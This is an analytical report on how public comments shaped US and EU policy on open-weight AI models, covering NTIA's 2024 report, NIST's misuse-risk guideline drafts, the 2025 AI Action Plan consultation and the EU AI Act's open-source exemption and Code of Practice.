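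The evidence on outreach is harder to judge. NTIA claimed "extensive stakeholder outreach" and mentioned two public events, but in that passage it gave no dates, names or attendance. Davidson's speech on 21 March at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, may have been at one of them. Aaronson found no outreach beyond Davidson's speeches, but NTIA did not have to publish every contact, so there may have been more. Outsiders cannot tell whom NTIA heard from in any meetings it did not describe. NTIA also cited a response from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, dated May 2024, well after the deadline for public comments.

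Some commenters were pleased with the report, including New America's Open Technology Institute, whose *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed NTIA's broad approach on the day the report appeared. The report cites the institute's comment in three notes, and its conclusion suited the institute's longstanding support for open technology, so the institute's approval is weak evidence that NTIA listened to everyone.

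### Comparison with Australia and Colombia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared NTIA's consultation with one in Australia on responsible AI and one in Colombia on a national plan for adopting AI. It extended the IAP2 scale with two levels between consulting and involving, one for acknowledging comments and one for being responsive to them. It found that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but had not been responsive.

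| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open model weights | Responsible AI | Plan for adopting AI |
| Comments open | February to March 2024 | June to August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| What followed | Report to the president | Interim response, then an advisory group | Final plan, six days after closing |

The consultations differed greatly despite their identical ratings. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the responses and incorporated relevant contributions. But the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry marked no changes. Colombia is the only one of the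 three cases where readers can compare a draft with the final text, and the comparison gives little support to the ministry's account.

Australia did much more. Its industry department held 12 meetings, including a virtual town hall with 345 participants, and nearly 550 people took part in all. In January 2024 it published an interim response that summarised the comments and matched concerns with planned measures. It replied to particular submissions, including those of the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards, in line with submissions calling for specialised oversight. Nevertheless, Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had really changed policy in response to the comments.

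Aaronson and Moreno's standard comes close to equating a response with agreement. But a government can explain why it disagrees with an objection and keep its policy, and the person who objected will at least know the reason. Australia came much nearer to doing this than the United States did, perhaps partly because of public pressure. Its consultation overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used automated methods to claim welfare repayments unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment on AI.

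They also stress that less than one percent of each country's population responded, but that is a poor measure. One percent of Americans would be more than three million people, and the 22 million comments on net neutrality did not give the FCC a better picture of public opinion. The Australian case suggests it is more useful to compare whether commenters could later find an answer to what they had said. NTIA could have provided one by adding a chapter on the main proposals and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

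### After January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order under which NTIA had written its report. The report's recommendations to the previous president had no legal force, so the new administration could ignore them without repealing anything. In April 2025, Aaronson thought it was unclear whether the administration would promote open-source AI.

NTIA's monitoring plan was more vulnerable to the change than its advice against restricting open weights. The government could follow that advice by doing nothing, while the monitoring plan needed staff, money and officials willing to set thresholds for risks that had not yet appeared. One part of the plan has since gone ahead outside the US government, as Raschka, Epoch AI and the UK's AISI now publish estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

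## NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, before and after comments

NTIA published no draft of its report, so outsiders can't see what it would have said without the comments. The effect of comments is easier to study at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of the Commerce Department. In July 2024, its AI Safety Institute (separate from the UK's AISI) released draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It took comments until 9 September and released a revised draft in January 2025. Readers can compare the two drafts and look for comments that explain the differences. The guidelines were voluntary, so the institute had no legal duty to respond to comments.

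### What the July draft expected of developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) sets out seven objectives. A developer should anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, decide how much risk to accept, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and publish an account of all this. The institute listed practices under each objective and described them as examples that would not suit every case.

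Developers of open-weight models had trouble with three of the objectives. The one on theft called for keeping the weights secret, which makes little sense if the developer intends to publish them. The one on release said that a developer should widen access to a model, for instance by publishing its weights, only when it had adequately managed the risk of misuse, and should otherwise consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. The one on misuse after release relied on powers that the operator of a closed service has, but that a developer loses once thousands of people hold copies of its model. The institute recommended automated systems to detect misuse, and plans for responding to it that might include restricting access. An appendix of example safeguards added blocking unsafe requests and rolling a model back to an earlier version.

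Some of the later changes addressed a part of the problem that the institute had noticed on its own. It had recommended theft protection only where necessary to manage misuse. It had also told developers whose weights were widely available to consider other ways of monitoring, and to plan how misuse of one model would affect decisions about the next. When it invited comments, it asked how the guidelines could better reflect how risk depends on the way a developer releases a model.

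### What commenters asked for

In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024), writing as a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, complained that the institute had treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Of the 14 example safeguards in the draft's appendix, he counted nine that an open developer could not use and a tenth that seemed to warn against publishing weights at all. His count is slightly too harsh, because one of the nine was to try a model with a limited audience and widen access gradually, which a developer can do before publishing the weights. But Ball was right that most of the safeguards assumed the developer would keep control of the model after release.

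The AI Alliance, the coalition that Meta and IBM founded, commented on the objectives one by one. It wanted the institute to say that secrecy matters only for proprietary models. It proposed replacing monitoring and withdrawal with steps an open developer can take, such as testing a model adversarially before release, giving users safety tools, and setting up a way for people to report harmful outputs. It also wanted the institute to give responsibilities to the companies that adapt and deploy models, since a developer cannot supervise them all.

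Several commenters wanted the institute to adopt marginal risk, the comparison with existing tools that NTIA used in a report published four days after the July draft. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, Jung (2024) argued that the two Commerce Department documents took "irreconcilable positions" on open models. Jung asked for separate guidelines for open and closed developers or, failing that, a revision specifying which practices applied to whom. The trade association SIIA thought the draft treated models too uniformly, and suggested using marginal risk to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for guidelines tailored to both open and closed models.

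Jung overstated the conflict when he wrote that the draft mentioned weighing benefits only once, in a footnote on its last page. The institute had also told developers to weigh benefits when deciding how much risk to accept. Elsewhere it told them to estimate how much a model would help a malicious person compared with other models and digital tools that person could already use. This estimate is a marginal-risk comparison, although the institute did not call it that. The institute cited the academics' paper on the subject to support it, but left the comparison out of its advice on releasing a model, where open developers would most have wanted it.

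The commenters offered few measurements. Ball asserted, without a source, that open-source AI had caused no major security incident. The AI Alliance cited a forecast that AI could add $10 trillion to the world economy, but the forecast covers AI in general and is of little use in judging the effects of publishing weights. The commenters' most useful contribution was showing the institute which passages would not work for a developer who cannot control the copies of its model.

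### The two drafts compared

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) keeps the seven objectives but rewrites much of the text under them. The table lists the main changes that affect open models or marginal risk. "Requested" means that at least one of the commenters above asked for the change or objected to the old passage. This does not prove that the comment caused the change.

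| Passage | July 2024 | January 2025 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Comparison with existing tools, without the term | Named in the scope and in the steps for assessing risk | Requested (Jung, AI Alliance, SIIA) |
| Protecting the model | Manage the risks of theft, where necessary | Prevent unauthorised access, with "if necessary" in the heading | Requested (AI Alliance, Ball) |
| Release when risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay | Requested in substance (Jung) |
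| Planned responses to misuse | Restrict access or strengthen safeguards | Strengthen safeguards or add new ones | Requested (AI Alliance) |
| Reports of misuse of published weights | No specific safeguard | A feedback mechanism, and work with hosting platforms | Requested (AI Alliance) |
| Other companies' roles | Brief mention | A new section covering eight groups | Requested (AI Alliance, SIIA) |
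| Staged release | Widen the audience gradually | Also consider selling access before publishing weights | Unknown |
| Benefits of access to weights | A note on weighing them | Note removed | Unknown, and contrary to requests |
| Chemical, biological and cyber risks | No separate guidance | Two appendices, about 28 pages | NIST's own |

The Federal Register notice lists the two appendices in the last row separately from the changes "based on the previous round of public comment". The sources of the other changes are harder to identify. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the new draft, credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It lists marginal risk, open models and the wider supply chain among five main updates but does not name the commenters behind any of them.

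The most visible change is in the treatment of marginal risk. The institute wrote that the guidelines apply to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", and the new appendix on cyberattacks gives an example of how to calculate it. In the example, a model automates a task that takes up a fifth of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so an attacker can carry out 25 percent more in the same period. If such attacks now cost victims $100 million a year, the model's marginal risk is $25 million a year. The institute warned that the real effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

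The institute's list of example safeguards grew from 14 to 20. A developer that publishes its weights could use at least nine of the 20, compared with the four that Ball counted in the old list. The additions include measures that do not depend on controlling the model, such as working with cybersecurity specialists to repair weak infrastructure and with scientists to improve the screening of DNA orders. The list still includes suspending users and rolling back models.

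Ball asked for guidance on training methods that make it hard for people to strip out a model's safeguards, and the AI Alliance asked for rewards for people who report security flaws. Both items are in the January draft, but they were already in the July draft. Someone who read only the comments and the January draft could wrongly conclude that NIST added them in response to these requests.

Open developers did not get everything they wanted. The institute wrote one set of guidelines for all developers and mostly did not mark which practices suit open models. It also removed the note that developers should weigh limits on access to weights against the benefits for innovation and research, although Jung and the AI Alliance had both asked for more attention to the benefits of openness. Developers should now consider the costs and benefits of their planned safeguards. These could include what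 people lose when a developer withholds weights, but the institute no longer said so.

The recommendation on staged release might also slow open developers down. It asks them to consider offering a model through a controlled service, to learn its effects, before making the weights available. None of the five commenters described above asked for this. Google had proposed something similar to NTIA, and many supporters of openness in that docket had accepted some delay for the most advanced models. The institute may have taken the idea from that docket, from another commenter, or from its own staff.

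### How much the comments explain

The case that comments changed the guidelines is weakest on marginal risk, although commenters requested that change most often. The institute already knew the academics' work, and it cited both their paper and NTIA's report when it introduced the term in the January draft. Two agencies in the same department would probably have aligned their terms even if Jung had not pointed out the difference. NTIA's commenters may therefore have influenced NIST indirectly, by helping to establish the term in NTIA's report. Other parts of the government were also moving towards openness. The AI Alliance quoted favourable statements about open models from the Federal Trade Commission, which published its statement before the July draft, and from the cybersecurity agency CISA.

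The new section on other companies' roles may also have a source outside the comments. In July the institute had already cited a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI about how to divide responsibility for open models among developers, hosts and others. The cyber and biological appendices can be traced more clearly to a memorandum of October 2024, in which the president told the institute to issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks.

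The feedback mechanism for published weights is the change most likely to have come from the comments, because it is specific, closely resembles what the AI Alliance proposed, and had no equivalent for open models in the July draft. The smaller edits to the passages on theft and on responding to misuse also match the group's comment, although the institute had already qualified its July advice on both points. The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The texts give that claim some support, though the coalition had good reason to tell its members that its lobbying worked.

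Groups worried about the dangers of AI also reported success. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on when developers should take each step. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had asked in its comment on the July draft for objectives that followed a model's life cycle from planning to release and beyond. AISI kept its seven objectives but added a diagram placing them along that cycle. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The January draft still excludes accidents.

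Comparing the two versions gives stronger evidence that comments had an effect than NTIA's endnotes do, because NIST said that comments had led to changes and readers can see changes that fit them. The evidence is stronger for the comments as a group than for any one of them. The pattern resembles Shapiro's finding that agencies writing federal rules were more willing to clarify than to change the substance. Open developers got clearer conditions, better-chosen examples and some advice they could follow, but requests for separate guidelines and more weight on benefits failed.

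### After the January draft

The institute released the January draft on the 15th, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted the guidelines. The draft also rested on an act of Congress, so it kept part of its legal basis. A second comment period ran until 15 March 2025. Among the commenters were the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, which published its letter as *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025).

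In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST. No final version of the guidelines appears to have followed. The clearest sign of their later status, though a weak one, is a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article on the blog of the company BABL AI. The update described the guidelines as still active as of August 2025. Without a later version, nobody can check whether the second round of comments changed anything. The changes open developers obtained in the first round remain in a draft of voluntary guidelines.

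## The 2025 AI Action Plan request for information

Three weeks after NIST released its second draft, the White House opened a much larger consultation. President Trump had signed an executive order on 23 January 2025 that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the public what the plan should contain. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded, and most of the individuals wrote about copyright. Far fewer wrote about open-weight models, but the plan included a passage favourable to open models and left out copyright.

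### What the White House asked

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 6 February, with comments due by 15 March. NTIA had asked the public 52 questions about open weights alone, but OSTP asked none. Instead, it listed 19 topics, including "open source development" and intellectual property, and invited people to suggest policy actions on any of them.

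OSTP said the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. In the notice, OSTP blamed President Biden's revoked executive order for hampering them. People who wanted limits on releasing weights could still comment, but they would be arguing against the plan's stated aim.

OSTP limited each response to 15 pages, which would have ruled out a filing as long as Meta's comment to NTIA. The limit is a simple protection against the volume of material that worried Wagner. OSTP also allowed only one response per person or institution, but companies could still comment a second time through a coalition. Avoq (2025) filed a comment for a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which also filed their own.

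Commenters had to state that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", which makes their influence harder to trace. OSTP could copy a commenter's proposal into the plan word for word without citing it. NTIA's endnotes, by contrast, at least show whom its staff had read.

### Ten thousand comments

A week after the deadline, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments. The final count is 10,068, according to *Comments Received in Response to Request for Information*, a page published by NITRD, the federal office that collected them. The count probably rose because staff were still processing submissions. The White House (2025) described a seven-week comment period, but that is true only if counted from the executive order. The notice itself was open for 37 days.

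Organisations sent about 755 of the comments, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is under 8 percent, compared with 26 percent in the NTIA docket. More than 9,000 individuals sent the rest, and IAPP says nearly all of them raised copyright. IAPP does not explain how it counted, and "nearly all" may be too strong, but copyright was clearly the main subject.

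Some of these individuals used a template. The illustrator Adam Szymczak sent one copy, which the government published as a *Comment on Request for Information* (Szymczak, 2025). The writer describes themselves as "an everyday American" with a small business serving the entertainment industry, and accuses OpenAI and Google of seeking special exemptions from copyright law. They ask the government to ensure that artists can consent to the use of their work, to encourage a market in licences, and to make developers disclose their training data. The letter does not name an organiser. Tran and colleagues print two more copies, one from the owner of an animation business and one from an artist employed in the industry, that differ by only a few words. NITRD said it had removed duplicates, but it evidently did not count lightly edited letters as duplicates. The total of 10,068 therefore overstates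 the number of separate arguments, though it is unclear by how much.

The Hollywood campaign was more open about its origins. MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws* reports that Bryn Mooser and Natasha Lyonne, co-founders of the film company Asteria, circulated a letter that more than 400 people in the industry signed. CBS News lists Bette Midler, Paul Simon and Mark Ruffalo among them. The organisers also posted the text on a petition site, as *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, and asked others to sign. A joint letter adds one comment to a docket however many people sign it, while a template adds one for every sender, so each campaign's share of the comments has little to do with how much support it had.

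Professional bodies, including the Copyright Alliance (2025), sent detailed comments on the same side. The Association of American Publishers urged the government to reject broader readings of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and to condemn training on pirated books (Publishers Weekly, *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan*). The Authors Guild asked for an antitrust exemption that would let authors license their work collectively (*AG Submits Guidance for National AI Action Plan*).

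Both the template and the Hollywood letter responded to proposals that OpenAI and Google had just made to OSTP. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*, said that letting American models learn from copyrighted material would keep the country from forfeiting its lead to China. Google asked for exceptions covering text and data mining. The companies' published comments helped prompt thousands of others.

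### Two studies of the comments

For the Harvard working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 responses closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort all 10,068. The model put each sender into one of three groups and gave each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or open AI innovator. In an earlier trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on the worldview about 85 percent. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but both models could have made the same mistakes, and the researchers report correcting only a few labels by hand.

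The final set contained 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last label is misleading because it covers not only individuals, charities and universities but also trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase.

The model discarded the remaining 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One asked for data centres in Utah. Another called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future, although that is an opinion on what the government should encourage. Carvão and colleagues describe the 463 comments that fitted only one worldview as deeply sceptical of AI, with copyright theft as the dominant complaint. Their six-category scheme has no obvious place for someone who wants the industry to stop. They also call the docket a representative snapshot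 of American opinion, but it cannot be representative because the commenters were self-selected.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the same docket with the finished plan. They used topic modelling, in which software clusters words that tend to occur together and treats each cluster as a subject. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on their lives, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

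This is good evidence that companies and the administration discussed the same topics, but weaker evidence that companies persuaded anybody. Topic modelling identifies what people discuss, not which side they take, so a company asking for less regulation and a plan promising more would share a topic. The White House had also announced its interest in dominance and development before the first comment arrived, so the plan would probably have resembled the business comments even if officials had read none of them.

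### What commenters said about open weights

Carvão and colleagues give the fullest account of what companies said about open models, quoting from their comments. Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models, including in national security, because an agency can run one on its own machines and keep sensitive data there. It also wanted the government to promote American open models abroad, and it opposed export controls on their weights. The internet company Cloudflare likewise asked the government to permit the "free global transfer" of open-source models.

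IBM repeated the common argument that outside scrutiny helps people find flaws in open models. It asked the government to give smaller organisations computing power and data, possibly by funding the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that shares both with researchers. The US Chamber of Commerce also wanted investment in the programme.

OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false choice. In 2024 it had asked NTIA for pre-release risk assessments of the most expensive models. When discussing open models in its 2025 comment to OSTP, it focused on distribution and said that supplying them to developers in allied countries would strengthen America's advantage. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* lists OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the supporters of more open-source AI.

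Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Carvão and colleagues take this as opposition to openness, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean restricting only where companies may keep their copies of closed models, or it could also cover open models, which would amount to a ban on publishing them. Anthropic also said that if evidence of critical national security risks emerged, the government should require developers to test for them.

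The same study classes Amazon with Anthropic as seeing openness as a security risk, but the Amazon passage it quotes is about using AI to improve cyber defence and does not mention open models. The paper quotes Google on state laws and on publishing model documentation, but does not report Google's position on open weights.

Outside the companies, most organisations that discussed openness wanted more of it. The Open Source Initiative asked OSTP to make open-source AI a foundation of the plan, and Hugging Face made a similar request. MIT's computer science laboratory favoured keeping a "healthy mix" of open and proprietary licensing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggested that government, companies and universities develop open tools together. Groups worried about catastrophic risk appear less often in these accounts than in NTIA's docket. Carvão and colleagues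 included the Center for AI Policy in their close reading, but their discussion of safety advocates draws on two companies, Anthropic and Intel.

### Evidence and the race with China

Commenters supplied little technical evidence on open weights. IBM gave the most specific evidence, citing research on "self-destructing models", which are trained to be hard to adapt for harmful purposes. If the technique works against determined users, it would address one of the main objections to release. MIT's laboratory also pointed to research on new ways of limiting how people use a model, and added that neither kind of licence would keep expertise from determined, well-resourced adversaries. This last point is an untested marginal-risk argument. Meta's point about sensitive data needs no experiment, because it follows from how downloading works.

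Many of the other comments cited competition with China. IBM warned that overly restrictive rules would slow America's "ability to win this technological race". Meta said that export controls on open weights would only weaken the United States and help its rivals. Anthropic worried that the theft of a single advanced model could undo export controls on chips, because the thief would get a model trained on those chips without buying them.

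Meta and Anthropic share a goal but disagree about what happens abroad when American weights are or are not available. Meta thinks foreign developers who cannot get an American open model will use a Chinese one. Anthropic thinks a sufficiently capable American model in Chinese hands does more damage than the loss of those customers. Officials could have tested Meta's claim with figures on which models developers in other countries download and build on. To test Anthropic's, they would have needed an estimate of how much a released model speeds up a rival's own work. The quoted passages contain neither, so they did not help officials decide which company's fear was better founded.

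### What the plan did with the requests

The White House published the plan, a 28-page advisory document with no legal force, on 23 July 2025. IAPP distinguished between themes that organisations had raised, themes that came mainly from the administration, and common requests that the plan left out. It placed support for open-source and open-weight research in the first group, as part of a wider desire for public-private cooperation.

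The AI Action Plan let developers decide whether to release their models openly and directed agencies to create a supportive environment for those who did. Its reasons were similar to those in the comments, including independence from suppliers, privacy for sensitive data and the chance that American open models would become global standards. Agencies were to improve researchers' and start-ups' access to computing power, continue work on the National AI Research Resource, and have NTIA bring people together to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

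| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Support open models | Meta, IBM, Open Source Initiative, Hugging Face | Adopted as a general aim |
| Fund shared computing for research | IBM, US Chamber of Commerce | Support for the existing programme |
| No export controls on open weights | Meta, Cloudflare | No new controls on weights |
| Export restrictions on certain weights | Anthropic | Left out |
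| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly, through conditions on federal funding |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Left out |
| Consent and licensing for creators | Artists, authors, publishers | Left out |

Supporters of open models did well, but the plan gave them only encouragement and a few tasks for agencies. The closest match in the table, on shared computing, concerns a programme the government had been piloting since 2024, so backing it required no new idea from commenters.

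### Other explanations for the open-weight passage

The plan's support for open models has at least three plausible causes besides the comments. One is that officials already supported open models. NTIA had advised against restrictions the year before, under a president with quite different views on regulation, so leaving developers free to publish weights continued existing policy.

One of those officials, Dean Ball, had estimated support for open models in NTIA's docket and criticised NIST's first draft for neglecting them. He joined OSTP in April 2025 and became the plan's main staff author. His views on open models were public long before the comment period closed. He had also studied the comments to NTIA and may have drawn on them when working on the plan. The 2024 docket might therefore have influenced the 2025 plan through him, which comparing the texts would not show.

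Direct lobbying is another possibility, but it is hard to assess because private meetings leave no public file. The companies with the most to say in the docket could also talk to officials privately. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that defended open models to NTIA and also commented in 2025. People with such connections hardly need a docket to make their views known. But Krishnan and his former firm may have shared the same views before either dealt with the White House.

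The third cause is R1, a model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 performed close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests, and within a week technology shares had fallen sharply and Trump had called it a wake-up call for American industry. The request for comment went out ten days later. R1 changed the argument over open weights for people worried about China, because withholding American models could no longer keep strong open models off the market, and a Chinese rival's models might become the standard. R1 did not show that American releases would win users back from Chinese models, or that releasing a much more capable model would be safe.

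R1 probably explains the plan's interest in American leadership in open models better than any single comment does, because it reached officials first and made a much stronger impression. The comments could still have helped by suggesting how to respond. For example, the task given to NTIA is specific enough that it could have come from a submission. All the comments are public, so readers can check whether any of them proposed it.

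### How copyright fared

The plan included neither the consent and licensing provisions that artists had requested nor the copyright protection for AI training that OpenAI and Google had sought. A Georgetown Law analysis described the omission of copyright as surprising because lawsuits over training data are among the industry's biggest concerns.

The artists may have contributed to the plan's silence on copyright. Thousands of letters and the support of film stars could have made an explicit exemption look politically risky, and research on mass comments suggests that their number matters through its effect on politicians. But the plan also avoided privacy legislation, which no comparable campaign had made controversial, and IAPP attributes both omissions partly to a wish to stay out of legislative fights. Courts were already hearing copyright lawsuits, which also gave the White House an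 easy reason to wait.

In his speech launching the plan, Trump said that copyright enforcement should not hold back AI development. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) reports that the Association of American Publishers had welcomed the plan before hearing his remarks. The same article covers a bipartisan Senate bill that would make technology companies liable for using people's personal data without express consent, so the issue had supporters in Congress regardless of the White House's position.

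In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. The Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI* says the recommendations repeated the White House's view that training on copyrighted material is fair use. The template letter had attacked that view a year earlier.

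## The European Union's consultations on open-source models

The European Union's consultations after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 were mainly about how to apply the law, whereas the White House asked the public what its AI policy should be. Developers of open-weight models had the most at stake in the Act's exemption for models released under a "free and open-source licence". Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify it for the exemption, because the licence may still limit what people can do with them.

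### What the exemption covers

The Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

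Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and need no representative, but they must still have the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, justifies this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on the grounds that anyone can examine a model whose weights, architecture and instructions are public, but an open licence reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

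The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack, whatever the licence. The argument over licences therefore matters much less for these models, which cause the most worry about misuse, than for smaller ones.

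Lawmakers left several terms vague. The articles that create the exemption require a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Only a recital, a passage in the law's preamble, covers the conditions the licence may still contain, such as crediting the original developer and distributing copies under the same or comparable terms. Another recital explains what counts as earning money from a model. Lawmakers also did not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Instead, they told the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act.

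Jordan Maris, who says they created the exemption while working for the EU, later became a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative. In an online discussion of the initiative's article *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris wrote that nobody knew at the time what open-source AI meant. Training data was the hardest problem, because if the definition required developers to publish their data, one copyrighted image could disqualify every model trained on it. According to Maris, a large technology company suggested to lawmakers that publishing the weights was enough, which appealed to them because it avoided these problems.

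### What organisations wanted in 2020

The Commission received more responses to its white paper on options for regulation than to any other consultation on the Act. It received 1,216 between February and June 2020, before it had proposed any text. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of them, excluding private citizens, non-EU organisations and anonymous respondents. Companies and business associations sent 40 percent of the 505.

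The questionnaire asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerned they were about various dangers of AI and how important they considered certain mandatory requirements. Businesses averaged about 3.9 on the dangers, while academics, charities and other groups averaged between 4.4 and 4.6. On the requirements, businesses averaged 4.2 and the others between 4.5 and 4.8, so most businesses still supported rules, though less strongly than the other groups. The differences were larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

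Tallberg and colleagues measured what organisations asked for but not whether they got it, and the questions they used did not concern open models. Asking everyone the same closed questions did let researchers compare the answers directly, whereas Carvão and colleagues needed a language model to sort the free-form comments to the White House.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act also called for a code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. On 30 July 2024 the Commission asked for views on what the code should contain. The EU AI Office (2024), which oversees these rules within the Commission, particularly invited responses from civil society, rights holders and academics. The consultation received 427 submissions. The Commission later listed the kinds of organisation that had replied, from model providers to rights holders, but not how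 many of each.

Thirteen independent experts then wrote the code, with about 1,000 participants in four working groups. They published successive drafts and surveyed participants about them. According to the chairs' introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336. The chairs also held workshops for model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

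Open-source developers objected to two requirements in the early drafts. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, explains that both would have forced developers to restrict how people used their models, which an open-source licence does not allow. The Open Source Initiative raised the problem in the first round of feedback. When the second draft was no better, it and like-minded organisations wrote to the chairs. In the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, the experts allowed providers to state that they had no acceptable use policy, the document that lists what users may not do. They also exempted open-source models from a copyright measure that would have required such restrictions.

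This is some of the clearest evidence from any consultation on open models that comments influenced the outcome. The objection was specific, and the experts left the problem in place once but fixed it after the letter. The commenters also seem to have pointed out something about how open licences work that the experts had overlooked. But Maris acknowledged that the change on use policies covered every general-purpose model, so developers of closed models also benefited and may have asked for it too.

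### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded in their April 2025 report *Coded for Privileged Access* that large companies had too much influence over the code. The report drew on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), the groups found that providers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American technology companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. In the workshops open to others, such as charities, publishers and small firms, participants could mostly only vote for questions and comments on an online platform.

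Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunities through the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept as stated, because the chairs themselves listed provider workshops among their activities. However, the campaigners' comparison leaves out the written surveys, which the Open Source Initiative used to object. The experts also had a legitimate reason to meet providers, since they were writing technical duties for a few companies and needed to know whether those companies could carry them out.

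To tell whether the workshops weakened the code, one would need a record of what companies asked for there and a comparison with the next draft. Two further complaints followed in June. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. According to Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint was about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

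### What changed in the guidelines

The Commission consulted on its guidelines separately, from 22 April to 22 May 2025. In *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it reported input from "hundreds of stakeholders" but gave no exact number or breakdown. It also took advice from a pool of experts and showed a draft to the member states. Readers can compare the AI Office's proposals in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) with the guidelines the Commission published in July.

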